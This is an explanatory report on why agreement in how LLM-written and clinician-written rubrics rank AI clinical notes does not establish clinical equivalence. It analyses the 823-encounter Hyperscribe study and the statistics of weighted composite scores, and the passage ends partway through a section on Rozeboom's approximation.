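# Ranking agreement between LLM and clinician rubrics, and why it does not show clinical equivalence

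## Clinical rubrics and what it means for two of them to agree

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from its origins in educational measurement to its present use in scoring the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In medicine, that output is mostly text, such as visit notes drafted from recordings, chart summaries, and answers to patients' questions about drugs. More than 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI in their professional work, double the share in 2023, and documentation and summarization account for most of that use.

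Such text is hard to score because two good notes of the same visit may have almost no sentences in common. A program that counts the words a note shares with a reference note can also easily miss a wrong dose. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, makes this objection to the standard word-overlap metrics and adds that an evaluator has to judge completeness, fit with the clinical context and safety as well as factual correctness. Clinicians can do all of this, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer who changes a prompt every week cannot ask a panel of doctors to reread every note each time. With a rubric, a clinician writes down once what a good note for a given case must contain, and a person or a program can check any number of later notes against the list.

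LLMs can write rubrics too. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM-written and clinician-written rubrics on 823 clinical encounters, and put the cost of an LLM-written rubric at about a thousandth of a clinician's. The usual argument for trusting the cheaper rubric is that it ranks the same outputs in much the same order as the clinician's. Shah and colleagues call their finding "a statement about ranking behavior, not clinical equivalence", and point out that two rubrics can put the same notes in an identical order while emphasizing different clinical dimensions, such as medication accuracy, completeness or brevity. Clinical equivalence is the much stronger claim that one evaluation could replace the other without a clinically important change in scores, missed errors or decisions. The question in this report is what ranking agreement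 does support, and what else anyone would need to know before swapping one rubric for the other.

### Authors, scorers and scores

Scoring with a rubric involves two roles. The rubric author writes the criteria and sets their weights, and the scorer judges how far an output meets each criterion. A clinician or an LLM can fill either role, which gives four combinations. Shah and colleagues consider clinicians in both roles the most valid arrangement, but far too expensive to repeat for every new version of a system. A clinician author with an LLM scorer keeps the expert's judgment in the rubric and automates the scoring. An LLM in both roles makes the process fully automatic. They consider an LLM author with a clinician scorer wasteful, because it uses the clinician's time for scoring, the less valuable task.

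An LLM used as a scorer is an LLM judge, whether or not it works from a written rubric. Scoring and writing the rubric are separate roles, and evidence about an LLM in one is not evidence about it in the other. An LLM judge might apply a clinician's criteria exactly as the clinician would, yet write quite different criteria if asked.

Shah and colleagues turn the scorer's verdicts into a number with a weighted average. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, always positive, and the scorer gives it a satisfaction *s*ᵢ between 0 (not met) and 1 (fully met), then

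score = 100 × (sum of *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ) / (sum of *w*ᵢ).

Suppose a doctor has raised a patient's dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, from 10 mg to 20 mg, and the patient has also mentioned knee pain. A three-criterion rubric for the note, with a scorer's verdicts on two drafts, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lisinopril dose is correct | 5 | 1 | 0 |
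| Every problem discussed is present | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No repetition of what the chart already holds | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Draft 1 scores 100 × (5 + 1.5 + 0) / 10 = 65. Draft 2 scores 100 × (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 50. If a different author, who cares more about short notes, sets the weights at 2, 3 and 5, draft 1 falls to 35 and draft 2 rises to 80, even though the scorer's verdicts are the same. Draft 2 gets half the points under the first rubric despite containing the wrong dose, because in a weighted average, strength on one criterion makes up for failure on another, even where no clinician would accept the trade.

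HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric collection of this kind, and much later research draws on it. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote its rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion consists of a statement and a number of points, positive or negative, and that the scorer marks it as met or not met. Most criteria belong to a single conversation. In the portion that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, 35,028 of 41,180 criteria did, and the rest came from HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which are shared across conversations. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on clinical evidence synthesis that follows HealthBench's scoring,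 subtracts penalties from the positive points earned, stops at zero, and divides by the positive points available. A response that earns 8 points out of 10 and incurs a 4-point penalty therefore scores 40% instead of 80%. Although physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, an LLM, GPT-4.1, scores the responses. Physicians also graded 29,511 responses against the consensus criteria, and researchers can check an LLM scorer against those grades. The grades are evidence only about scoring, since physicians had already written the criteria.

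### Agreement in order

The statistic that Shah and colleagues use for ranking agreement is Kendall's tau, which works by counting pairs. Take any two notes. If both rubrics place the same note higher, the pair is concordant; if they place different notes higher, it is discordant. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs,

and the result runs from −1, for a reversed order, to +1, for the same order. Two unrelated rankings give a tau of about 0 on average.

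Suppose the clinician's rubric ranks five notes A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and the LLM's rubric ranks them A, C, B, D, E. Five notes make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The two orders differ only on B and C, so 9 pairs are concordant and 1 is discordant, and tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Tau would also be 0.8 if the swapped neighbours were the two best notes or the two worst.

Tau is easier to read as a share of pairs. When there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, and a line of algebra gives

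share of pairs in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2.

A tau of 0.42, which appears in the 823-encounter study, thus means that the two rubrics order 71% of pairs alike. With ten notes, and so 45 pairs, the rubrics agree on the order of about 32 pairs and disagree on 13. The baseline for the 71% is 50%, rather than the 0 used for tau, because two unrelated rankings would order half the pairs alike on average. The conversion fails when notes tie, which is not unusual here because several good notes may all score 100. A pair with equal scores under either rubric is neither concordant nor discordant, and versions of tau differ in how they treat such pairs.

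### Order, scores and decisions

Tau depends only on order. Score agreement is a separate matter, namely how close the two sets of scores are, and so is decision agreement, which is whether the two rubrics lead to the same action, such as releasing a note or holding it for review. Here are three notes, with a rule that a note needs 80 for release:

| Note | Clinician's rubric | LLM's rubric |
|---|---|---|
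| A | 90 | 98 |
| B | 70 | 92 |
| C | 50 | 85 |

The two rubrics put the notes in the same order, so tau is 1, but their scores differ by about 22 points on average. Only one of the three notes goes out under the clinician's rubric, while all three go out under the LLM's. Notes can also come out in reverse order under two rubrics that lead to the same decisions. If the clinician's rubric gives three notes 81, 80 and 79, and the LLM's gives them 79, 80 and 81, tau is −1, but no score differs by more than 2 points, and with a pass mark of 75 all three notes pass under both rubrics. Identical scores guarantee the same order and, with the same pass mark, the same decisions, but neither the same order nor the same decisions guarantees identical scores.

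These are made-up numbers, but the same gap appears in real data. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points in severity. The human marks came from online correction platforms with little documentation, but the 219-point spread stays the same if the judges' own average replaces those marks as the reference. At a pass mark, the worst-case share of false fails was 56%, and it dropped to 10% after Sunkavalli adjusted the judges' scales using a set of human-marked essays. A constant offset like this is easy to correct, but only once someone has collected the human scores that reveal it, and the adjustment did not remove the judges' disagreements about particular essays. Both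 limits matter for rubrics too.

Graders of law examinations face the same problem, and *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports a statistic for each level of agreement. Rank correlation measures agreement on order. Mean absolute error measures the distance between scores, which correlation misses when a judge is uniformly too strict. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance on whether the candidate passes. A study of clinical rubrics that reports only tau covers only agreement on order.

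### What agreement is evidence of

In testing theory, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so a rubric is never valid in general. A developer choosing between two versions of a note-writing system mostly needs the rubric to rank them correctly. A hospital that wants to file notes without a clinician's review needs to know that a note with a wrong dose will not pass, and evidence that the rubric ranks versions correctly may be almost useless for that purpose.

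*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a distinction between two kinds of evidence for a measure's validity. Convergent evidence is agreement with another measure of the same thing, preferably one obtained by a quite different method. Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement with measures of other things. The paper shows why discriminant evidence matters with a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. The subtests on memory for faces, sense of humor and recognition of mental states correlated modestly with one another, at 0.23 to 0.31. But each also correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the subtest of ordinary mental alertness that used the most similar kind of task, so the test gave no sign of measuring social intelligence as something separate from mental alertness.

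Campbell and Fiske propose measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. For rubrics, the traits would be clinical dimensions and the methods would be rubric authors. Scores for medication accuracy under the clinician's criteria should correlate with scores for medication accuracy under the LLM's criteria, and more strongly than with the LLM rubric's scores for completeness or brevity. Overall rankings don't allow this comparison, because each rubric's weighted average merges the dimensions. Ranking agreement is convergent evidence from two methods and one trait, which Campbell and Fiske call a fragment of the full table. They found such fragments common in the literature of their time and thought they were likely to hide how poor the measurement was.

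Two rubrics with little clinical content in common could rank notes alike because both favor long ones, and tau would not distinguish this from agreement about good care. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared LLM judges' verdicts on medical answers to the same question, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position in the list. On one of its two datasets, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points higher on the rubric. On the other, which has longer conversations, the gain in rank reached about three places. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they have room for more of what a patient needs. HealthBench scores are also sensitive to length, so the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical LLM, gives a second set of scores that deducts a fixed amount for every character beyond 2,000.

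The weight that convergence deserves also depends on how independent the two measures are. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum: agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and it counts toward validity only as the methods grow more different. The clinician's rubric and the LLM's rubric have different authors, which is the difference being studied, but in the study by Shah and colleagues the same LLM scorer applied both. If that scorer favors long or fluent notes, it will do so under either rubric, which will raise tau regardless of what either author thought clinically important.

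## The study that compared LLM and clinician rubrics on 823 encounters

Shah and colleagues published their comparison in April 2026. The notes came from Hyperscribe, an AI agent from Canvas Medical that writes into the company's own electronic health record (EHR) system. Hyperscribe transcribes a visit and turns the conversation into structured chart entries, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a plan, instead of one block of free text. Canvas Medical's product announcement, *The Age Old Battle of Healthcare*, calls it a "clinical copilot" that takes notes with access to the patient's whole chart.

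Most of the 823 encounters are excerpts from longer ones. Each case consists of a stretch of transcript, the patient's note as it stood when that stretch began, and the patient's history. The median transcript has 419 words, about three minutes of talk. Of the cases, 736 come from real visits by 168 patients. The team generated the other 87 with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to cover situations that were rare in the recordings, such as serious mental illness. Clinicians who were not told where a case came from recognized the synthetic ones in 95 of 110 judgments, according to a companion paper on the same data, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). Primary care, psychiatry and oncology dominate the set. Only 4.4% of cases, or about 36, are high-acuity, meaning that the patient's condition was severe.

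### How the clinicians and the LLM wrote their rubrics

Twenty clinicians wrote the human rubrics. Two of them worked independently on each case, producing 1,646 rubrics in total. Each clinician read the transcript and history, compared three to five notes from different configurations of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria, starting from either a blank page or a rubric pre-filled from the case.

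A clinician's rubric also had to pass an acceptance test. The LLM scorer applied the rubric three times to the note the clinician had called best and three times to the one the clinician had called worst, and the team accepted the rubric only if

highest score of the worst note < lowest score of the best note.

If the best note scores 88, 90 and 91 over three runs and the worst scores 60, 72 and 85, the rubric passes because the worst note's highest score is below the best note's lowest. If the 85 were an 89, the rubric would fail, even though the two averages would be 16 points apart. The test is strict about consistency, but it requires no particular margin and compares only two notes.

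The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed the test, and the team used two per case. In the companion paper, Shah and colleagues quote a reviewer who felt that some cases were about finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring scheme. The test also favors criteria that suit an LLM scorer. If a criterion matters to the clinician but the LLM scores it inconsistently, the rubric is more likely to fail, which gives the clinician a reason to reword or drop the criterion.

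For the LLM side, o3 wrote one rubric per case. Its rubrics have the same format as the clinicians', but o3 worked under different conditions:

| | Clinicians' rubrics | o3's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics per case | 2 | 1 |
| Material available | Transcript, history, existing note, and 3–5 Hyperscribe notes | Transcript, history and existing note |
| Brief | Clinical accuracy, appropriate clinical actions, fit with workflow, safety | How faithfully the note records the conversation, given the chart |
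| Number of criteria | 1 to 15, median 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Acceptance test | Yes | No |

Some of these differences probably lower the agreement between the two rubrics. A clinician who had just read a note with a wrong dose could write a criterion for that error, while o3 had to write criteria for errors that might occur. Only the clinicians' instructions mentioned safety, so differences in the rubrics' content could come from the instructions as much as from whether a clinician or o3 wrote them.

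The design also pushes agreement up by requiring every LLM and clinician rubric to include one criterion on completeness relative to the transcript and one on not repeating what is already in the chart. (The reported minimum of one criterion per rubric seems inconsistent with this rule.) A rubric with five criteria would therefore have two on topics its writer did not choose. The effect on agreement depends on the weights of those two criteria, which Shah and colleagues do not report.

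### Separation, stability and rising scores

One LLM scoring agent applied all the rubrics. For each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, the team generated ten notes per case, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models, for a total of 57,610 notes. The agent scored every note twice under each of the case's three rubrics.

On the clinicians' own rubrics, the best note beat the worst by a median of 82.9 points and a mean of 68.5, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 43.0 to 95.6. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the rubrics capture the clinicians' judgments in a form that a program can apply. The rubrics do this to some extent, but each clinician wrote the criteria after seeing both notes, and the team had already dropped the rubrics that failed to separate them, so a large gap between those two notes is unsurprising. A harder test would use new notes that the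 same clinician had ranked without a rubric. The study has no such rankings, and the 57,610 notes from the seven versions have only rubric scores.

Repeated scoring gave nearly the same numbers. The median difference between runs was zero for clinicians' rubrics and 0.75 points for o3's, and 95% of the differences were no larger than 8.0 and 8.5 points respectively. Shah and colleagues infer that score differences between versions reflect note quality rather than variability in scoring. The inference holds for random variation, but a scorer that overlooks the same missing allergy on every run would also give stable scores. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes how LLM judges miss omissions in AI-written clinical notes, and completeness was one of two criteria required in every rubric in the Hyperscribe study.

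*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also suggests how much the consistency of LLM scorers depends on written criteria. When two graders from the same model family rated how serious an omission was without a rubric, they agreed 66% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.18. With a rubric that defined three grades and gave worked examples, two graders from different model families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 test items. In a far smaller check against human judgment, one independent clinician graded 12 findings blind, matched the rubric's grade on nine, and was one grade away on the other three.

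The median score stayed at 83% to 84% through the first four versions of Hyperscribe, then rose to about 95% in the fifth and remained there. The rise coincided with a move to newer underlying LLMs. Earlier changes to prompts, guardrails and data structures had barely moved the median.

### Ranking agreement across seven versions

To measure ranking agreement, Shah and colleagues ranked the ten notes for each case and version by their scores under each rubric. They then computed Kendall's tau between the two clinicians' rubrics, and between each clinician's rubric and o3's. The table gives the scores and the median tau for each version.

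| Version and main change | Median score | Middle half of scores | Clinician–clinician tau | Clinician–LLM tau | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0 | 54.2–90.0 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.16 |
| 2. Prompts and guardrails | 83.9 | 50.7–90.0 | 0.51 | 0.36 | −0.15 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6 | 50.0–89.9 | 0.57 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| 4. Detection by note section | 83.3 | 58.5–89.0 | 0.47 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
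| 5. Newer underlying LLMs | 94.7 | 81.0–100 | 0.38 | 0.45 | +0.07 |
| 6. Cheaper LLMs for simple stages | 94.8 | 81.0–100 | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3 | 80.0–100 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

For the first four versions, a clinician's rubric agreed better with the other clinician's than with o3's. At version 5 it agreed better with o3's, and by version 7 the median agreement was the same for both. Ignoring ties, the clinicians' rubrics put about 77.5% of pairs in the same order at version 1, compared with 69.5% for a clinician's rubric and o3's. At version 5 the figures were 69% and 72.5%. Each case has 45 pairs, so o3's largest lead was one or two pairs per case.

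Shah and colleagues also report the average distance between a note's ranks under two rubrics. In versions 5 to 7, this was 1.79 to 1.83 places out of ten between a clinician's rubric and o3's, and 1.96 to 2.02 between the two clinicians' rubrics. For two random orderings of ten notes, the average distance would be 3.3 places. Both kinds of pair therefore agree much better than chance, but neither comes close to producing identical rankings.

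The small differences in the last three rows need some caution because Shah and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the 736 real cases come from only 168 patients, so they provide less information than 736 unrelated cases would. Ties are also a problem. In versions 5 to 7, the upper quartile of scores is 100, so at least a quarter of the scores are tied at the maximum, but Shah and colleagues do not specify which version of tau they use or what happens when all ten notes tie.

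The paper gives two explanations for the reversal. One is ceiling compression, in which scores bunch near the maximum as outputs improve. This makes notes harder to rank and so lowers agreement between any two rubrics. The other is that the LLM's rubrics improved, but the companion paper counts rubric generation as a one-off cost, and the same 823 LLM rubrics were apparently used for all seven versions.

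"Clinician–clinician agreement" here compares the rankings produced when one LLM applied two doctors' lists of criteria to the same ten notes. The doctors wrote their lists while looking at other notes and did not read and rank these ten themselves. If a doctor's list left out something the doctor would have noticed on reading a note, tau reflects only what is on the list.

The make-up of each set of ten notes also matters, because half come from one vendor's models and half from the other's. Clinicians who did not know which vendor's model had produced a note picked Anthropic's as best at a rate of 72.1% and OpenAI's at 56.8%. Of the 45 pairs in a set, 25 compare notes from different vendors and 20 compare notes from the same vendor. Take the extreme case, in which both rubrics place all five notes from one vendor above all five from the other, and order the notes within each vendor at random.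 They would agree on the 25 cross-vendor pairs and, on average, on 10 of the remaining 20, so that

tau = (35 − 10) / 45 = 0.56.

That is higher than any clinician–LLM figure in the table, and it requires no agreement about which of one vendor's notes is better. The real difference between vendors is surely smaller than this. Still, much of a tau of about 0.4 could come from the difference between vendors. Separate taus for each vendor's five notes would show how much, but the study does not report them.

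### What the rubrics cost, and the proposal to mix them

The clinicians logged 919 hours over five months, or 17.7 minutes for each of 3,108 accepted rubrics, though the dataset table gives 3,060. At $100 an hour, each rubric cost about $29.50. o3 used 2.05 million input tokens at $2 per million and 1.23 million output tokens at $8 per million, which cost about $14 for all 823 rubrics, or about $0.02 each.

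The two prices do not cover the same work, because the clinicians' hours include training, reading the case, choosing the best and worst notes, and guessing whether the case was real. However, only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics went into the comparison, and dividing the cost of the hours by that number gives about $56 per rubric. Because the two prices differ by a factor of a thousand or more, neither adjustment matters much.

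LLM rubrics reduce a cost that a developer pays only once. Clinicians spent 919 hours, worth about $92,000 at the same rate, on rubrics that served all seven versions of Hyperscribe. In the companion paper, Shah and colleagues put the cost of generating and scoring notes at about $3,600 for each new version, regardless of who wrote the rubrics. Cheaper rubrics therefore help most when a developer wants to add many new cases, such as encounters in a specialty that the benchmark barely covers.

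The study tested only LLM scoring, so it has no data from clinicians scoring these notes with a rubric. Shah and colleagues recommend mixing the two kinds of rubric. LLM-written rubrics would handle routine, high-coverage testing, including checks that a new version has not made the notes worse, and teams would keep checking those rubrics against a baseline of clinician-written ones. The share written by clinicians would be a governance decision, since a lower share cuts cost and widens coverage but must still be high enough to tie the evaluation to expert judgment.

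At the study's prices, this setting mainly determines how much is spent on clinicians' time. If clinicians write 100 of 1,000 new rubrics, those 100 cost $2,950 and the LLM's 900 cost $18. Measuring the clinician baseline takes two clinician rubrics per case, so 100 rubrics would be enough to measure it on only 50 cases.

The proposal seems sensible, but Shah and colleagues leave the right mix to further research and do not propose a level of agreement below which a team should stop relying on the LLM's rubrics. A single percentage also does not determine which cases the clinicians should take. If 50 double-checked cases were spread evenly over a set like this one, about two would be high acuity.

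These choices affect what reaches patients' charts. Canvas Medical's *How We Govern Clinical AI* says that every candidate version runs against the full benchmark before deployment and that "no change ships without quantitative evidence." It also says that expert clinicians write the rubrics. If LLM-written rubrics replaced some of these, they would provide part of the evidence used to decide whether to release a version.

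### Limits, and what the study left unmeasured

Shah and colleagues warn that their result concerns ranking and not clinical equivalence. They also deny that it shows LLMs understand clinical reasoning, or that clinicians can stop writing rubrics. In their view, clinicians who have the full context should still decide what counts as correct in a given case. Elsewhere they are less careful. Their conclusion describes automated rubrics as capturing "quality signals aligned with clinical judgment", and the companion paper refers readers to the ranking comparison for the trade-off in quality between a $0.02 rubric and a $29.50 one, although tau alone is not enough to judge that trade-off.

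The paper acknowledges that all the notes come from one AI system inside one EHR, and that the rubrics assess whether a note faithfully documents the visit, not whether the doctor's reasoning was sound or the patient did better afterwards. Canvas Medical paid for the work. Four of the nine authors are its employees or contractors, and the other five took part as clinician evaluators. The paper calls for independent validation on other EHR systems, clinical domains and AI architectures.

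No replication, revised version or published critique seems to have appeared yet. The code for Hyperscribe is public, and the authors say the de-identified cases and rubrics are available through PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data. However, their reference list gives the dataset, called ScribeBench, as "submission pending", and the companion paper's entry for it is also a placeholder. Until the data are released, other researchers cannot run the comparisons that the two papers omit.

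The companion paper has some evidence from outside the rubrics, in 107 comments that clinicians left while using Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. The share reporting errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0% over those months, which fits with the rise in rubric scores. The most common complaint, in 39.3% of comments, was that Hyperscribe had failed to produce proper chart entries, and one recurring example was a treatment plan that was too short. The rubric writers also found treatment plans among the hardest things to turn into criteria, and one found the rubrics "very generic", mainly for treatment plans. Two rubrics could therefore agree about the parts of a note that are easy to write criteria for, and both be weak on a part that users complained about. Another 20.6% of comments concerned the recording controls and other workflow problems, which a rubric for the finished note cannot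 detect. Shah and colleagues do not link individual comments to scores under either kind of rubric.

Shah and colleagues could have made several more comparisons without collecting new data. A developer mostly wants to know whether version 5 is better than version 4, but they computed tau among ten notes from the same version. They do not report median scores separately for clinicians' rubrics and o3's, so it is unclear whether o3's rubrics alone would have shown the jump to 95%, or a jump of the same size. It is also unclear how closely the two sets of scores agreed, and whether o3's rubrics consistently gave higher scores. Nor do they report how often o3's rubric scored the note the clinician judged best above the one judged worst, which is the test used for the clinicians' rubrics.

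The study provides even less evidence about decisions on individual notes. It sets no pass mark, counts no false passes, and has no set of notes with known errors for comparing what each rubric misses. It also doesn't report tau values by specialty or acuity. About 36 of the 823 cases were high-acuity, so the median could look much the same even if agreement on those cases were poor.

Shah and colleagues also did not compare the contents of the rubrics. Apart from the two compulsory topics, their results do not show whether o3 and the clinicians included the same criteria or how each distributed the weights.

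## Why rubrics with different weights can produce the same ranking

Two authors can disagree sharply about what matters in a note and still write rubrics that rank a set of notes identically. Suppose rubric A gives medication accuracy a weight of 6, completeness 3 and brevity 1, while rubric B gives them 1, 3 and 6. A scorer marks five notes on each dimension, and both rubrics use the same marks:

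| Note | Medication accuracy | Completeness | Brevity | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 85 | 75 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 59 | 54 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 32 | 27 |
| 5 (wrong dose) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 90 |

On the first four notes the rubrics agree perfectly, and tau is 1. The reason lies in the notes. Each of the four is better than the next on all three dimensions, and the gap between two notes' scores is

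gap = 100 × (sum of *w*ᵢ × difference on dimension *i*) / (sum of *w*ᵢ).

If one note scores higher than another on every criterion, its total is higher under any positive weights. Weights of 600, 3 and 1 would give the same order, and so would rubric B without its medication criterion, which scores the four notes 100, 73, 53 and 27. A tau of 1 on these notes is therefore no evidence of how either author weighs a wrong dose, or even of whether both rubrics mention doses.

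Note 5 is complete and brief but has the wrong dose. Rubric A ranks it fourth of five, below notes 2 and 3, while rubric B ranks it second, above both. That makes 8 of the 10 pairs concordant and 2 discordant, so tau falls to (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Compared with note 2, note 5 scores 0.9 lower on medication accuracy, 0.2 higher on completeness and 0.3 higher on brevity. With rubric A's weights, the loss is 5.4 and the gains total 0.9, so note 2 ranks higher. With rubric B's weights, the loss is only 0.9 and the gains total 2.4, so note 5 ranks higher. Adding note 5 lowers tau without any change to the rubrics, because their existing difference in weights now affects the ranking.

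*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures this weakness with failure score retention, the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If medication accuracy is the only essential criterion, retention is 40% for rubric A and 90% for rubric B. Anyone can compute it from the weights alone, before scoring any notes. Aich and colleagues also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, for professional and computing tasks, gave more weight to the less essential requirements. A panel of personas played by an LLM decided what was essential, so the count depends on that panel's judgment. Still, it suggests that a rubric written by humans won't necessarily have sensible weights.

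### The correlation between two weighted sums

Real notes seldom line up as neatly as notes 1 to 4, so it helps to have a formula for the general case. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be a note's scores on the clinical dimensions, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the notes. One rubric's score is the sum of the *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and the other's is the sum of the *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. (Dividing by the total weight affects neither the order nor the correlation.) Let S be the table of correlations between the dimensions, with 1s on its diagonal. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances between their parts, so

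covariance = sum over all *i* and *j* of *w*ᵢ*v*ⱼSᵢⱼ = w′Sv.

The variance of a sum is its covariance with itself, which is w′Sw for the first rubric and v′Sv for the second. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = w′Sv / √(w′Sw × v′Sv).

Take four dimensions, with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) in one rubric and (1, 1, 2, 4) in the other. If every pair of dimensions has the same correlation *r*, then

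w′Sv = (1 − *r*) × (sum of *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ) + *r* × (sum of *w*ᵢ) × (sum of *v*ᵢ).

The products *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ add up to 12, the squared weights of each rubric add up to 22, and the weights of each rubric add up to 8. The correlation between the two rubrics' scores is therefore

(12(1 − *r*) + 64*r*) / (22(1 − *r*) + 64*r*).

| Correlation between dimensions | Correlation between rubric scores | Approximate tau |
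|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The last column is calculated as tau = (2/π) × arcsin(correlation), which is exact for normally distributed scores and only a guide for other distributions.

The term 64*r* appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and reflects what the dimensions have in common. When notes that are good on one dimension tend to be good on the others, any sensible set of weights captures that general quality, and the choice of weights has little effect on the score. At a correlation of 0.8 between dimensions, two authors with nearly opposite priorities would produce rubrics that rank the notes similarly.

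Shah and colleagues report a clinician–LLM tau of 0.42 for the latest version of Hyperscribe. The same conversion turns this into a correlation of about 0.61, roughly what the two opposed rubrics above would produce if the dimensions were almost unrelated. A tau of that size does not rule out that o3's weights were opposed to the clinicians', but it is not evidence that they were, because the criteria also differed and many scores were tied at 100.

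The formula's weights apply to rescaled scores, whereas a rubric's weights apply to raw ones. Individual Psychometrics' *Composite Scores*, a textbook chapter on combining test results, warns that adding raw scores implicitly weights each one by its standard deviation. A criterion's influence on the ranking is therefore its written weight times its standard deviation across the notes. Suppose one note in 400 has a wrong dose and the rest are correct. The standard deviation of medication accuracy is then about 0.05, and a weight of 6 gives it an influence of 0.3. Brevity, with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, also has an influence of 0.3. This matters for safety because a rubric can give medication accuracy six times the weight of brevity without giving it any more influence on the overall pattern of scores.

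### The case for ignoring weights

In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that with enough positively correlated variables, almost any two weighted sums of them will be nearly interchangeable. His paper, *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables when there is no dependent variable*, covers the case where there is no outcome against which to check either sum. The same is true when two rubrics are compared on notes that no clinician has ranked. The theorem is about how well the sums agree with each other, so two sums of badly chosen variables will agree as well as two sums of good ones.

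Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, used the result to advise psychologists to weight every predictor equally, provided that higher values of each predictor go with better outcomes and the predictors correlate positively with one another. Wainer also gave a theorem about how much explained variance this loses. If *k* uncorrelated predictors have true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing all the weights with 0.5 should reduce the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain by less than *k*/96 on average.

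*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 80 judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten pieces of information. The judges' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average. Formulas with random weights of the correct sign averaged 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. The best possible weights, fitted to the same students, reached 0.69. Dawes borrows the phrase "flat maximum" to describe how, near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the result. Even with two uncorrelated variables, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, since the formula above gives (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8.

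In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical combination of the features they had coded did. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining that information.

This conclusion supports using rubrics, because a rubric separates looking at the variables from combining them, but it gives much less support to replacing the clinician who writes the rubric. In all of these studies, people who knew the field had chosen the variables, and only the weights varied. Dawes and a colleague had earlier written that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then to know how to add. An LLM that writes a rubric chooses the variables as well as how to combine them. A clinician's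 list with an LLM's weights would be much closer to the case Dawes defends.

### The conditions, and how well rubrics meet them

The loss in Wainer's theorem should be *k*/48, twice the published figure, because the variance of a uniform distribution half a unit wide is 0.5² / 12 = 1/48. Rozeboom (1979) pointed out a more basic problem in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*. If uncorrelated predictors have weights that average 0.5, each predictor explains, on average, more than a quarter of the outcome's variance. Four would explain more than all of it, which is impossible, so the theorem applies to at most three predictors.

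Rozeboom replaced it with an approximation that covers any number of items:

squared correlation with the equally weighted score ≈ 1 / (1 + *c*²(1 − α)).

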